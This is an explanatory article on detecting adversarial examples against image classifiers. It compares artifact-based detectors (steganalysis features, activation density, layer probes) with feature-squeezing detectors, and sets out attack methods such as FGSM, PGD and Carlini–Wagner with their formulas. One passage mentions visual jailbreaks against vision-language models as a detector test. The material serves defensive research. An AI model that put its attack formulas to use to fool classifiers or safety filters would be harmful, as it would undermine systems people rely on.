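# Detecting adversarial examples by inspecting inputs, by comparing model responses, or by both

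## What do the two kinds of detector look at?

An adversarial example is an input that somebody has deliberately changed slightly so that a machine-learning model misclassifies it. The usual illustration is a photograph of a panda, which the image classifier GoogLeNet labels "panda" with 57.7% confidence, according to *Convolutional neural networks*, an overview of such classifiers for radiologists. When a pattern of noise too faint for a person to see is added, the same network labels the picture "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) computed that pattern from the network itself in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*.

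A detector is a program that runs alongside the classifier and tries to flag such inputs before anyone acts on the label. This is harder than comparing the two pandas side by side, because the detector has no original to compare its input with. Researchers have mostly taken two approaches.

An artifact-based detector looks for statistical traces of the perturbation, which is the difference between the adversarial example and the original. In the panda picture, the noise shifted each colour value up or down by the same small amount, regardless of what the photograph showed there, and a detector could search the pixels for this pattern. It could also run the picture through GoogLeNet and compare the activations, the numbers that the network's internal units compute, with those that photographs of real gibbons produce.

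A squeezing-based detector compares the classifier's answers on two versions of a picture instead of examining the picture's grain. One version is the original, and the other is a simplified copy made by a squeezer, a fixed transformation that removes detail, for instance by rounding colours or smoothing neighbouring pixels. If the classifier labels the original "gibbon" and the smoothed copy "panda", the detector raises an alarm. An unaltered picture of a panda should be labelled "panda" both times.

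(The panda has a catch. As KDnuggets' *Deep Learning Adversarial Examples* explains, the change applies to the 32-bit numbers that go into the network and is too small to alter the picture's 8-bit version. Ordinary image files store 8 bits per colour, so saving the "gibbon" to disk would turn it back into a panda. An attacker who can only upload files has to make a somewhat bigger change.)

### How big is a small change?

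Here x is the original input, x′ is the altered one, and g is the function that gives the classifier's label. *Feature Squeezing* (Xu, Evans and Qi, 2017), which introduced squeezing as a detector, defines a targeted attack as one that finds an x′ with g(x′) = t, where t is a wrong label the attacker picked in advance. An untargeted attack only needs g(x′) ≠ g(x). In both cases, the distance between x and x′ must stay below some limit ε. The review *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models* (Aldahdooh, Hamidouche and colleagues, 2021) notes that targeted attacks tend to need larger perturbations and to succeed less often, since only one wrong label will do.

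*Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) defines the three standard measures of distance on pixel values that run from 0 to 1. L0 is the number of pixels that changed. L2 is the straight-line distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. L∞ ("L-infinity") is the largest change to any single value.

Which of two changes is larger can depend on the measure. A picture from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of tiny colour images in ten classes, has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 values in total. Shifting every value by 0.016 gives an L∞ of 0.016, an L2 of about 0.89 and an L0 of 1,024, because every pixel changes. Changing only the red value of one black pixel from 0 to 1 gives 1 on all three measures. The second change is therefore much smaller than the first by L0, but larger by L∞ and L2.

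Goodfellow and colleagues argue that shifts as small as 0.016 can change a label because they add up. A unit in the network multiplies each input value by a weight and sums the products, so a perturbation η changes the sum by w·η. If the attacker sets η = ε·sign(w), every term raises the sum, which grows by ε·m·n, where m is the average size of a weight and n is the number of input values. A colour photograph of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so with ε at 0.007 the sum grows by more than a thousand times the average weight. Random noise of the same strength has almost no effect, because its terms cancel out on average. Goodfellow and colleagues call the build-up of small shifts "accidental steganography", after the craft of hiding messages inside pictures.

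### The attacks

Nearly every comparison of detectors uses the same few attack algorithms. Most of them use the gradient, which measures how fast the classifier's error would change as each pixel value changed. The attacks differ in how large a perturbation they leave and in prediction confidence, which is how far the model's top class leads the runner-up.

FGSM, the fast gradient sign method, made the panda. It computes the gradient once and moves every value by the same step, in whichever direction raises the error J for the correct label y:

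x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

Here θ stands for the network's parameters. Carlini and Wagner point out that FGSM is designed to be fast rather than to find the smallest possible change, so its perturbations tend to be large. The network's predictions on FGSM examples range from hesitant to confident, depending on the dataset. FGSM is old, but *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) still presents it as a simple way to construct adversarial examples.

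BIM, the basic iterative method, repeats FGSM in smaller steps and clips the result after each step to keep every value within ε of the original. PGD, projected gradient descent, does the same from a random starting point inside that range. Both usually run well past the point where the label flips, which produces fairly large perturbations and confident wrong answers. Stopping earlier can make the perturbations much smaller. In *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*, Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017) ran BIM on CIFAR-10 and found an average L2 of 0.48 when they stopped at the first misclassification, and 2.14 when they ran it for a fixed number of steps well beyond that point.

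*DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) introduced an attack of the same name that treats the boundaries between classes as if they were flat, steps towards the nearest one, and repeats until the label changes. Because the attack stops just across the boundary, the perturbation is very small and the classifier's confidence in the new label is low. Sometimes it stops so close that converting the picture back to ordinary 24-bit colour undoes the attack. In the supplement to *Probing for Artifacts*, Rounds, Kingsland and colleagues (2020) report that only 2 of 993 pictures still fooled the classifier after this conversion. When they added a safety margin, more than 90% did.

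JSMA, the Jacobian-based saliency map attack, comes from *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (2015). It ranks pixels by how much changing them would raise the model's output for the target class and lower its outputs for the others, alters the top-ranked pixels heavily, and repeats. Only a few pixels change, and the model tends to have low confidence in its prediction.

The Carlini–Wagner attacks (C&W for short) turn the problem into an optimisation. They look for the perturbation δ that minimises ‖δ‖ + c·f(x + δ), where c is a weighting constant and

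f(x′) = max( max{Z(x′)ᵢ : i ≠ t} − Z(x′)ₜ , −κ )

Z holds the network's raw class scores. The term f decreases until the target class t outscores every other class by κ, so the attacker controls the prediction confidence by choosing κ. The L0, L2 and L∞ versions of the attack each keep the perturbation small under the norm they minimise.

DDN, the decoupled direction and norm attack, handles the direction of the perturbation separately from its length. It follows the gradient, then shortens the perturbation if the picture already fools the network and lengthens it if not. EAD, the elastic-net attack, adds a penalty to the C&W objective based on the sum of all absolute changes (the L1 measure), which concentrates the change in fewer values. Both attacks produce slight perturbations and mostly low-confidence predictions, though Chen, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Examples Detection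 Beyond Image Space*, describe EAD's confidence as "not quite low".

In 2017, Xu and colleagues measured several of these attacks on 100 CIFAR-10 images. The targeted attacks aim for the next class in the dataset's numbering.

| Attack | L∞ | L2 | Share of pixels changed | Confidence in the wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.016 | 0.863 | 99.7% | 84.85% |
| BIM | 0.008 | 0.368 | 99.3% | 95.29% |
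| DeepFool | 0.028 | 0.235 | 99.5% | 73.45% |
| C&W, L2 version | 0.034 | 0.288 | 76.8% | 97.90% |
| C&W, L∞ version | 0.012 | 0.446 | 99.0% | 98.22% |
| C&W, L0 version | 0.650 | 2.103 | 1.9% | 98.19% |
| JSMA | 0.896 | 4.954 | 7.9% | 43.29% |

For comparison, the classifier's average confidence on ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures was 92.15%.

It is safer to treat perturbation size and prediction confidence as separate properties of an attack. Chen and colleagues compared 500 clean images with adversarial ones and proposed that stronger perturbations come with higher confidence. This fits the attacks at their two extremes: DDN, with small perturbations and low confidence, and PGD, with large perturbations and high confidence. Other attacks in the table are exceptions. JSMA has the largest L2 perturbation and by far the lowest confidence, and the L2 version of C&W has perturbations about as small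 as DeepFool's but much higher confidence.

An attack's name doesn't tell you how large its perturbations are. FGSM's average L2 on CIFAR-10 is 0.863 in the table and 2.74 in Feinman and colleagues' experiments, because the experimenter chooses ε. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, Xu and colleagues got perturbations of nearly equal L2 from C&W and DeepFool (0.666 and 0.726). In the *Probing for Artifacts* supplement, C&W changed the average colour value about 66 times as much as DeepFool did on one ImageNet network. These two papers measure size differently and used different settings, so their numbers don't strictly contradict each other, but "detects C&W" can mean quite different things in different papers.

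### Scoring a detector, and who it is up against

Recall, which some papers call the detection rate or the true positive rate, is the share of adversarial examples that a detector flags. The false positive rate is the share of ordinary inputs that it flags. A detector that flags 80 of 100 adversarial examples and 50 of 1,000 ordinary inputs has a recall of 80% and a false positive rate of 5%. Recall means little without the false positive rate, since a detector that flags every input has a recall of 100%.

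Both numbers also depend on what the attacker knows. A static attacker knows the classifier but does not account for the detector. An adaptive attacker knows both and tries to fool them at once. Chen and colleagues call these attackers "oblivious" and "omniscient", while Aldahdooh and colleagues speak of zero and perfect knowledge. Aldahdooh and colleagues also describe a limited-knowledge attacker, who knows the type of detector but not its architecture or training data. In Chen and colleagues' formulation, the static attacker minimises the size of the perturbation plus the classifier's loss, and the adaptive attacker only adds the detector's loss to that sum.

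### What counts as an artifact

The word "artifact" has three uses in this literature, and they require different access to the classifier.

A perturbation leaves a noise-like residue in the image, which Chen and colleagues call "pixel artifacts". A detector can search for these without access to the classifier, using methods from steganalysis, the detection of hidden messages in pictures.

Feinman and colleagues use "artifacts" to mean unusual hidden activations. They reason that natural images occupy a thin region of the space of all possible images, and that a perturbation with no meaning to a person pushes an image out of that region. They look for this shift in the network's last hidden layer. Rounds and colleagues use the word in much the same way, but probe every activation in the network. Detectors like these need access to the classifier's internals.

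The remaining use concerns gradients. Chen and colleagues treat the classifier's top label as correct and compute the loss −log y, where y is the probability that the network gives to that label. They then compute the gradient of this loss with respect to each pixel. The loss and the gradient are larger when the prediction is less confident, so the gradient shows low confidence pixel by pixel. They call this gradient a "confidence artifact". *AdvCheck* (2023) describes a related detector, which measures how strongly the input contributes to the activations of one layer and flags unusually large values.

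### Where the line between the families blurs

The two kinds of detector can be distinguished by whether they compare the model's answers. An activation reader runs the classifier once and examines its internal activations, while a squeezing-based detector runs it at least twice and measures how much the outputs differ. Dividing detectors into those that inspect the input and those that inspect the model doesn't work, because an activation reader depends more heavily on the model than a squeezing-based detector, which needs only the model's outputs.

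Wu, Arora and colleagues (2020), in *Beating Attackers At Their Own Games*, divide earlier detectors in nearly the same way. Some measure how much an input's features vary under multiple perturbations, and others measure the input's distance from normal data. Their own detector fits neither description well, because it adds a single random perturbation and then examines the directions of the gradients that an attacker would follow from the perturbed input.

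Feinman and colleagues' paper uses both kinds of detector. One measure estimates how densely the training images of the predicted class surround the input in the last hidden layer, without comparing answers. The other runs the same picture through 50 copies of the network, each randomly thinned by dropout, and measures how much their answers vary. Xu and colleagues class this as "prediction inconsistency", along with their own feature squeezing, although dropout changes the network rather than the picture. The two measures behaved very differently in the 2017 experiments. When BIM stopped at the boundary on CIFAR-10, the dropout variation rose above the original picture's in 83.4% of cases and the density fell below the original's in 76.4%. When BIM continued well past the boundary, the variation rose in only 4.0% of cases, while the density fell in 98.8%. So it makes sense to sort detectors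 by what they measure rather than by paper.

Two other designs are closer to squeezing. Xu and colleagues report that Meng and Chen also compared the classifier's answers on the original image and a filtered one. Their filter was an autoencoder, a network trained to reproduce images through a compressed form, whereas a squeezer applies a fixed rule. *A New Defense Against Adversarial Images* (2019) uses two tests. The first adds random noise to the input and records how much the prediction changes. This is the same method as squeezing, except that noise adds detail instead of removing it. The second counts the gradient steps needed to change the input's label. This amounts to attacking the input again, and the count measures how close the image is to a class boundary.

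## How does an artifact-based detector find a perturbation?

An artifact-based detector turns each picture into a list of numbers and uses them to decide whether somebody has tampered with the picture. The main design choice is where to get the numbers. Taking them from the pixels requires the least computation, because the detector can read pixels without running the classifier.

### Counting patterns in the pixels

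The Spatial Rich Model (SRM) comes from steganalysis, the detection of hidden messages in files such as images. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph usually have similar values, so a program can guess each pixel from those around it. A hidden message makes these guesses slightly worse, and so does an adversarial perturbation. *Detection based Defense against Adversarial Examples from the Steganalysis Point of View* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) used SRM to look for these perturbations.

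SRM takes in only the picture. A filter predicts each pixel from its neighbours and subtracts the actual value, which leaves a residual. In the simplest case the prediction is just the next pixel to the right, so for a picture X the residual at row i and column j is

zᵢ,ⱼ = Xᵢ,ⱼ₊₁ − Xᵢ,ⱼ

This removes most of the picture's content and keeps the fine noise. SRM then rounds the residuals to multiples of a step q and clips them at ±T steps, so that a sharp edge has no more effect than a moderate one. Finally, it slides a window of four neighbouring residuals over the image and counts how often each combination of values occurs.

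Take a smooth row of eight pixels that brightens by one grey level (out of 255) at each step. Suppose an attack shifts every pixel up or down by one grey level, as a very weak FGSM attack would. With q = 1 and T = 2:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Pixels | 100, 101, 102, 103, 104, 105, 106, 107 | 101, 100, 101, 104, 103, 106, 107, 106 |
| Residuals | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | −1, 1, 3, −1, 3, 1, −1 |
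| Clipped residuals | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | −1, 1, 2, −1, 2, 1, −1 |
| Groups of four | (1, 1, 1, 1) four times | (−1, 1, 2, −1), (1, 2, −1, 2), (2, −1, 2, 1) and (−1, 2, 1, −1), once each |

The two rows look identical to a person, but their counts have nothing in common. Real photographs are noisier than these rows, so an attack shifts their counts rather than replacing them. The shift is still measurable because a picture of 224 × 224 pixels has about 49,000 horizontal windows to count. A CIFAR-10 picture has only 896, and Liu and colleagues say that their method does not perform very well on pictures that small.

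With T = 2, a group of four residuals can take 5⁴ = 625 forms. SRM repeats the count for 45 predictors, some of which take the smallest or largest of several residuals, and for more than one value of q. DDE Lab's *Feature Extractors for Steganalysis* (2011), a download page from the Binghamton University laboratory that developed SRM, lists the resulting 106 submodels, which contain 34,671 numbers in total.

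A classifier then uses the 34,671 counts to decide whether the picture is clean or adversarial. Liu and colleagues use an ensemble of simple linear classifiers. Each one takes a random subset of the counts and finds the weighted sum that best separates clean pictures from adversarial ones.

A 2018 test used 40,000 ImageNet photographs and a separate detector for each attack. SRM caught 97.9% of FGSM examples with a shift of two grey levels, 94.9% of DeepFool examples and 90.9% of C&W examples. The C&W detector also flagged 11.9% of clean photographs, which is a lot for a system that handles mostly ordinary pictures. A smaller steganalysis model with 686 features caught only 67.8% of the C&W examples, so SRM's extra predictors seem to help.

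Liu and colleagues improved SRM by giving more weight to windows that an attacker would probably alter. To find those windows, the detector runs its own attacks on the incoming picture, targeting 100 randomly chosen classes, and averages the results. This raised recall on C&W to 93.4%, but unlike plain SRM, the detector needs access to the classifier.

Researchers still use SRM for its original purpose, detecting steganography. In *On the Possible Detectability of Image-in-Image Steganography* (2026), which tests methods that hide one picture inside another, SRM detected one method with 80% accuracy and each of the others with over 99%.

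### Measuring density and disagreement

Feinman and colleagues replaced the thousands of counts with two measures computed from the classifier, the density and variation under dropout described in the previous section.

To compute the density, the detector runs the picture x through the network, notes the predicted class t, and reads the activations of the last hidden layer, φ(x). It then compares φ(x) with the activations of every training image in that class, a set called X_t:

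K(x, X_t) = Σ k(φ(x), φ(xᵢ)), summed over all xᵢ in X_t, where k(a, b) ∝ exp(−‖a − b‖² / σ²)

Each training image adds an amount that shrinks quickly with its distance from the picture. Without the constant factor, an image at distance σ adds 0.37, and one at 3σ adds about 0.0001. The sum is therefore large only if the picture is close to many training images of its supposed class. The bandwidth σ sets what counts as close. If σ is too small, the density consists of isolated spikes around the training images, and if it is too large, the density is nearly the same everywhere.

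To check the idea, Feinman and colleagues followed a few handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset through successive steps of the BIM attack. The density for the true class fell as the density for the wrong class rose, and they usually crossed near the step where the label changed. So the attack moves the picture towards the wrong class, and the density test only works if the attack stops before the picture gets there.

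The variation under dropout, which Feinman and colleagues call uncertainty, is meant for pictures that get too close for the density test. Dropout, a training technique, switches off units at random, so T = 50 runs of the same picture give 50 slightly different lists of class probabilities, ŷ₁ to ŷ₅₀. With ȳ as their average, the uncertainty is their variance:

U(x) = (1/T) Σ ŷᵢᵀŷᵢ − ȳᵀȳ

With two classes, U is 0 if all 50 runs output (1, 0). If half output (1, 0) and half output (0, 1), the first term is 1, the second is 0.5, and U is 0.5. Variance tends to be high near a class boundary, where losing a few units is enough to change the output.

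A picture can escape both tests if it is close to the wrong class's training images and far from any boundary. Feinman and colleagues describe such "pockets" as a serious difficulty. When the BIM attack runs well past the boundary, it defeats at least the uncertainty test, as the figures in the previous section showed.

A logistic regression standardises the two numbers, takes their weighted sum, and converts it into a probability that the image is adversarial. To find the weights, Feinman and colleagues attacked every correctly classified training image with FGSM, BIM, JSMA and C&W.

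AUROC, the area under the curve of recall against false positive rate, is the chance that a random adversarial example gets a more suspicious score than a random ordinary input, so guessing gives 50%. In 2017 the combined detector reached an AUROC of 92.6% on MNIST, 90.2% on a dataset of photographed house numbers and 85.5% on CIFAR-10. Within CIFAR-10, it ranged from 72.2% on FGSM to 95.4% on BIM run past the decision boundary.

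These scores are lower than SRM's, but the test was harder in one respect. Half of the "ordinary" pictures contained random noise of about the same size as the attacks' perturbations, so a detector could not do well just by flagging noise. Liu and colleagues used only clean photographs as their ordinary class, so their results don't show how often SRM would flag a picture from a grainy camera.

The uncertainty score also restricts which networks the detector can protect. The review *Adversarial Examples* (2018) objects that the score requires dropout, which many designers were then replacing with batch normalisation.

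### Probing every layer

Feinman and colleagues compute their density score from one layer. In *Probing for Artifacts*, Rounds and colleagues use every layer and train their detector to learn which features indicate a perturbation.

The detector is built on a trained ImageNet classifier whose weights are frozen, so its predictions don't change. Each layer has a small trainable block attached, called a probe, which compresses that layer's activations into K numbers. A second classifier takes the concatenated outputs of all the probes and labels the input "clean" or "adversarial". The probes and the second classifier are trained together.

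For the network Xception, with 91 probed layers and K = 16, the second classifier receives 1,456 numbers. Its simplest version passes them through one layer of 512 units. A larger version uses K = 32, arranges the numbers in a grid of 91 × 32, and hands the grid to MobileNet-v2, a compact image classifier, as if it were a picture. The paper's supplement, *Supplementary Information* (2020), lists the sizes:

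| Frozen network | Layers probed | K | Second classifier | Trainable parameters | Frozen parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xception | 91 | 8 | 512 units | 1,605,306 | 21,108,360 |
| Xception | 91 | 16 | 512 units | 2,962,194 | 21,108,360 |
| Xception | 91 | 32 | MobileNet-v2 | 7,043,842 | 21,122,632 |
| ResNet-50 | 121 | 32 | MobileNet-v2 | 7,252,270 | 23,861,068 |
| Inception-v3 | 216 | 32 | MobileNet-v2 | 6,676,290 | 22,042,080 |

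A second layer of 512 units added 262,656 parameters but did not help the detector catch more attacks. MobileNet-v2 did help, mostly with very faint perturbations such as DeepFool's.

The training examples came from the FGSM, DeepFool and C&W attacks. Rounds and colleagues ran each attack on 10,286 images per network and counted an attack as successful only if the image still fooled the network after conversion to 24-bit colour. They trained one detector on several attacks, hoping to make it more robust than one trained on a single attack.

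### What happens with an attack missing from training?

Low density and high variance are suspicious whatever the attack, so a detector could set a cut-off for either using only ordinary pictures. SRM's 34,671 counts and the probes' outputs don't indicate an attack by themselves, so a classifier has to learn from labelled examples which combinations do, and someone has to make those examples with particular attacks. Aldahdooh and colleagues call detectors that learn from adversarial examples supervised, and those that learn only from ordinary data unsupervised.

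Liu and colleagues state that they assume the defender knows the attack. For practical use, they suggest running a series of detectors, one for each well-known attack. But false alarms add up with each detector, so if four detectors each independently flag 5% of ordinary pictures, together they flag 18.5%. An attack that nobody anticipated may still go undetected.

In 2021 Chen and colleagues trained SRM on one of five attacks (C&W, DDN, EAD, PGD and one labelled SF) and tested it on the others, using ImageNet and Caltech-256, a smaller photograph collection. Many of the accuracies were around 50% on both datasets. With equal numbers of clean and adversarial pictures, random guessing would score the same. So would a detector that never flags a picture, which would have a recall of zero.

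Unfamiliar attacks explain only part of this. On ImageNet, SRM reached only 65.6% on DDN and 53.4% on SF even when it had trained on the same attack, so it had learned little that could transfer. Caltech-256 gives clearer evidence of poor transfer. SRM scored at least 78% there on every attack it had trained on, and 97.6% on C&W, so a fall to around 50% means that what it had learned about one attack did not apply to another. Chen and colleagues' own detector, which adds the gradient as evidence, transferred much better.

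Detectors that read activations can fail in the same way. *A Classifier-Agnostic Zero-Shot Adversarial Attack Detection via CLIP* (Krakover, Levi and colleagues, 2026) re-ran the Mahalanobis detector, which measures how far a picture's activations lie from the average for each class. One version was tuned separately for each attack, and the other assumed no knowledge of the attack. On the network ResNet-34, the attack-specific version had an AUROC of 91.5% against PGD, and the other had 13.1%. A score that far below 50% means that the detector usually gave clean pictures higher suspicion scores than adversarial ones. (The two versions had identical scores on FGSM, which suggests that the second was tuned on FGSM.) On ConvNeXt-Tiny, a newer network, however, the version without attack-specific tuning scored 98.3% against PGD, slightly more than the attack-specific one.

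Training a detector on a mixture of attacks may make it more useful, but testing it on the same mixture doesn't show how well it would detect a new attack. *NeuroTrace* (2026) trains a detector on several attack families, tests it on each of them, and calls the result "multi-attack robustness" rather than "attack-agnostic" detection. For a stricter test, it trains on attacks that use the classifier's internals and tests on attacks that don't, then does the reverse. Feinman and colleagues' main results provide little evidence about unseen attacks, because they fitted their logistic regression to examples from the same attacks they used for testing.

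### Choosing features that carry over

One response is to keep training on attacks but use features that many attacks should disturb alike. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *FeatureLens*, describe each picture with only 51 numbers:

- 9 describe how the picture's energy is spread over coarse and fine detail, as measured by a Fourier transform.
- 39 describe brightness gradients: their average, spread and entropy, plus a 36-bin histogram of their directions.
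- 2 describe the density of edges and the strength of texture.
- 1 measures how far the picture lies from a reference set of normal images.

A small classifier with 1,000 to 30,000 parameters makes the decision. Yang and colleagues tried a support vector machine, a two-layer neural network and an XGBoost model of 100 shallow decision trees.

When training and test used the same attack, accuracy was between 97.8% and 99.85% on FGSM, PGD, C&W and DAmageNet, a ready-made set of adversarial ImageNet pictures. When the test attack was new, it was between 86.2% and 99.6%. XGBoost averaged 95.2%, while two earlier detectors that Yang and colleagues tested in the same way averaged between 82% and 86%, depending on the training attack. XGBoost's results are far better than SRM's, though Yang and colleagues did not include SRM in their comparison.

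The neural network trained on C&W had the lowest score, an accuracy of 86.2% on DAmageNet, though its AUROC was 99.2%. It ranked nearly all the adversarial pictures above the clean ones, but its cut-off was in the wrong place. This problem is milder than SRM's because a defender can reset the cut-off using ordinary pictures, without examples of the new attack.

There are reasons to be cautious about these numbers. It is odd that 51 summary statistics should catch C&W with 99.7% accuracy when SRM, which uses 34,671, reached about 90% in Liu and colleagues' test and 87% on ImageNet in Chen and colleagues'. Larger perturbations could explain the gap, and so could any difference in how the clean and adversarial files were resized or saved, since resizing and saving both affect frequency statistics. Yang and colleagues also write that they reserved DAmageNet for testing, yet they report results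 for detectors trained on it.

Their proof that a straight line can separate the features of a picture from those of its adversarial copy adds little, because a line can separate any two different points. A detector has to separate all clean pictures from all adversarial ones with a single rule, without having both versions of a picture to compare.

Yang and colleagues also tried FeatureLens on visual jailbreaks, which are pictures altered to make a model that reads both images and text answer requests it should refuse. Accuracy was 86.8% when each colour value could change by at most 16/255, twice the 8/255 limit in Krakover and colleagues' tests, and 98.2% when there was no limit.

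*Provable Adversarial Detection* (Kaul, Babar and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that looks for a trace an attack cannot avoid leaving. It compares a picture's neighbours in two spaces. One is the network's internal representation, where an adversarial example moves towards the wrong class. The other is the picture's pixels, with each value rounded up or down to a nearby prime number according to a secret key. For example, 0.38 becomes 38 and then either 37 or 41. A small perturbation changes these rounded pixels much less than it changes the representation, so the picture tends to keep its old neighbours in the pixel space. The detector measures the mismatch with six numbers, and a support vector machine uses them to decide whether the picture is adversarial.

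The rounding resembles a squeezer, but the detector compares neighbourhoods rather than the classifier's answers. Kaul and colleagues prove that attacks create a mismatch, under assumptions about the gaps between primes and how the network responds to small changes. The guaranteed mismatch grows with perturbation strength, so it is smallest for faint attacks, which are already the hardest for artifact-based detectors to detect.

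### Inventing attacks, or doing without them

Another response is to train the detector on noise that no actual attack produced. In *Detecting Adversarial Data Using Perturbation Forgery*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) fit a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution to the perturbations of one common attack, such as FGSM. For each batch of training pictures, they randomly shift the distribution's mean and spread and draw new noise from it. They keep the noise only in selected places, mostly eye-catching areas and fine detail, and add it to half of the batch. The detector learns to tell the two halves apart. The forged noise is meant to surround the real attacks closely enough for the detector to recognise all of them.

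On ImageNet, this detector had an AUROC of 99.3% against MI-FGSM, an attack absent from its training, and took 4.85 seconds to process 100 images. A detector built on a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise, scored 99.2% and took 397 seconds. However, MI-FGSM is an easy test of detecting unseen attacks because it is FGSM repeated with momentum. Wang and colleagues also designed the method for attacks that use generative models to place noise unevenly, which are a better test of it.

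*Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that a detector trained on a single real attack can also detect others. Its detector was trained on PGD examples and still performed strongly on C&W, MI-FGSM and two other attacks without retraining.

Other designs use no adversarial examples for training at all. The detector of Yun, Masukawa and colleagues (2025), in *A Few Large Shifts*, learns how the layers of a network normally relate to one another. Small networks train on ordinary pictures to reconstruct the activations of earlier layers from those of the last one. If an attack has disturbed some layer in an unusual way, the reconstruction of that layer should be poor. With reconstruction errors e₁ to eₘ for m layers, the score is

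RT(x) = (log m − H) · log(average error)

H is the entropy of the errors after a softmax, which turns them into shares that add up to 1. With four layers, the first factor is 0 when the errors are equal and approaches log 4, or about 1.39, when one layer has nearly all the error. The score is therefore high when the errors are both large and concentrated in a few layers.

Yun and colleagues checked whether attacks behave this way on 12 combinations of dataset and network. They compared each clean picture with an altered copy and measured how much the difference grew from layer to layer. On average, 87.5% of attacked pictures showed at least one jump beyond the normal range, compared with 3.6% of harmlessly altered ones. This supports the idea behind the detector but doesn't measure its recall, because a detector in use has no clean copy to compare with. *Pulling Back the Curtain* (2025) also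 trains small networks on the intermediate layers using only ordinary pictures. Its networks separate the classes more widely so that a misplaced picture stands out more.

Krakover and colleagues detect perturbations with CLIP, a model that places pictures and captions in a common space, and do not use the protected classifier. Their detector measures how well a picture matches ten captions, such as "An image with noise" and "An image with corrupted pixels". It learns the direction in which these ten scores vary most across 200 clean pictures, and a new picture's position along this direction is its suspicion score.

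For pictures that fooled the network Wide-ResNet, the AUROC was 99.6% on FGSM and 99.7% on PGD, but only 78.0% on C&W and 77.6% on DeepFool. For ConvNeXt-Tiny, the AUROC on C&W and DeepFool fell to about 63%. Although the detector trains on no attacks, its designers chose the captions by their performance on a validation set and used adversarial pictures to select the method of combining the scores. Captions with almost the same meaning can perform very differently, and "A noisy image" was useless.

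Krakover and colleagues also looked into why C&W and DeepFool are harder to detect. Most of the other attacks add what looks like random noise, to which CLIP is sensitive. C&W and DeepFool perturbations follow the edges of objects, where they are easier to mistake for part of the image.

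## How does squeezing turn a changed answer into an alarm?

In a squeezing-based detector, the squeezer only has to remove enough of the adversarial noise to change the classifier's answer. The detector doesn't have to recognise the noise itself, so it matters less whether the noise follows the edges of objects or covers the whole picture. Xu and colleagues reasoned in 2017 that pictures contain far more detail than a classifier needs, and that the surplus gives attackers more ways to alter a picture. Squeezing removes some of these opportunities by turning many slightly different pictures into the same simplified one.

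A squeezer has to undo the attack's effect on adversarial examples while barely changing the classifier's answers on ordinary pictures. These requirements conflict because removing more detail usually damages both kinds of picture more.

### Three ways to remove detail

Colour-depth reduction rounds every colour value to one of a few levels. To keep i bits per colour, the squeezer multiplies each value (between 0 and 1) by 2ⁱ − 1, rounds the result to a whole number, and divides by 2ⁱ − 1. With 4 bits, the levels are 1/15 apart. A value of 0.400 becomes 6 and then 0.400 again. If FGSM raises it to 0.416, the product is 6.24, which also rounds to 6, so the change disappears.

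Rounding can also enlarge a change. At 4 bits, a value of 0.430 rounds down to 0.400, but if the attack raises it to 0.446, it rounds up to 0.467, which makes the change about four times as large. When values are evenly spread, a shift of 0.016 pushes about a quarter of them across a rounding boundary at 4 bits, and about half at 5 bits. Rounding therefore erases most of the small changes and enlarges the rest, so the average change stays about the same. This may partly explain why rounding does poorly against FGSM on colour photographs.

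Rounding works much better on MNIST's handwritten digits, where most pixels are nearly black or nearly white. The 1-bit squeezer turns pixels below 0.5 black and all others white, so a change of 0.30 has no effect on a pixel that started below 0.20 or above 0.80. In Xu and colleagues' tests, the squeezer raised the classifier's accuracy from 0% to 100% on adversarial examples made with the L∞ version of the C&W attack.

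Median smoothing replaces each pixel with the median of a small window around it. If eight pixels in a 3 × 3 window have values near 0.24 and an attack has set the ninth to 1, the median is still near 0.24, so the white dot vanishes. An average would have risen to about 0.32. Median smoothing also keeps the edges of objects fairly sharp.

Non-local means searches a larger area for patches that resemble the one around each pixel, and averages them. Noise tends to differ from patch to patch and cancel out, while the shared content remains. Xu and colleagues describe each setting with three numbers, so "13-3-2" means a search area of 13 × 13 pixels, patches of 3 × 3 and a filter strength of 2. They did not use this squeezer on MNIST, because similar patches are hard to find in such simple pictures.

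### From two answers to one score

Xu and colleagues point out that an attacker could exploit a system that trusted only the classifier's answer on the squeezed copy. If every pixel is either 0.49 or 0.51, a person sees plain grey, but the 1-bit squeezer turns the picture into any black-and-white image the attacker wants. Comparing the answers on the original and the copy exposes the attack, because the classifier is unlikely to give both the same answer.

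The detector compares the full lists of class probabilities, not only the top labels. If p(x) is the list for the original and p(x_sq) the list for the squeezed copy, the score is their L1 distance, which is the sum of the absolute differences:

score = Σ |p(x)ᵢ − p(x_sq)ᵢ|, summed over all classes i

The L1 distance between the classifier's probabilities before and after squeezing is 0 if squeezing doesn't change them. It reaches its maximum of 2 when the classifier puts all its probability on one class before squeezing and on another afterwards.

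Take a classifier with three classes, and a picture that it labels "dog" with a probability of 0.85. The detector makes three squeezed copies with the squeezers that Xu and colleagues chose for CIFAR-10:

| Version | Cat | Dog | Ship | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.10 | 0.85 | 0.05 | |
| 2 × 2 median smoothing | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 1.20 |
| Rounding to 5 bits | 0.15 | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
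| Non-local means (13-3-2) | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.60 |

For the smoothed copy, the score is |0.10 − 0.70| + |0.85 − 0.25| + |0.05 − 0.05| = 1.20. The detector compares the largest of the three scores with a threshold, which was 1.1402 on CIFAR-10. Since 1.20 is above the threshold, the detector flags the picture.

The score is twice the probability that moves between classes, so an alarm at this threshold requires more than 0.57 to move. The label can change without raising an alarm. For example, if squeezing swaps two classes' probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45, the label changes but the score is only 0.20.

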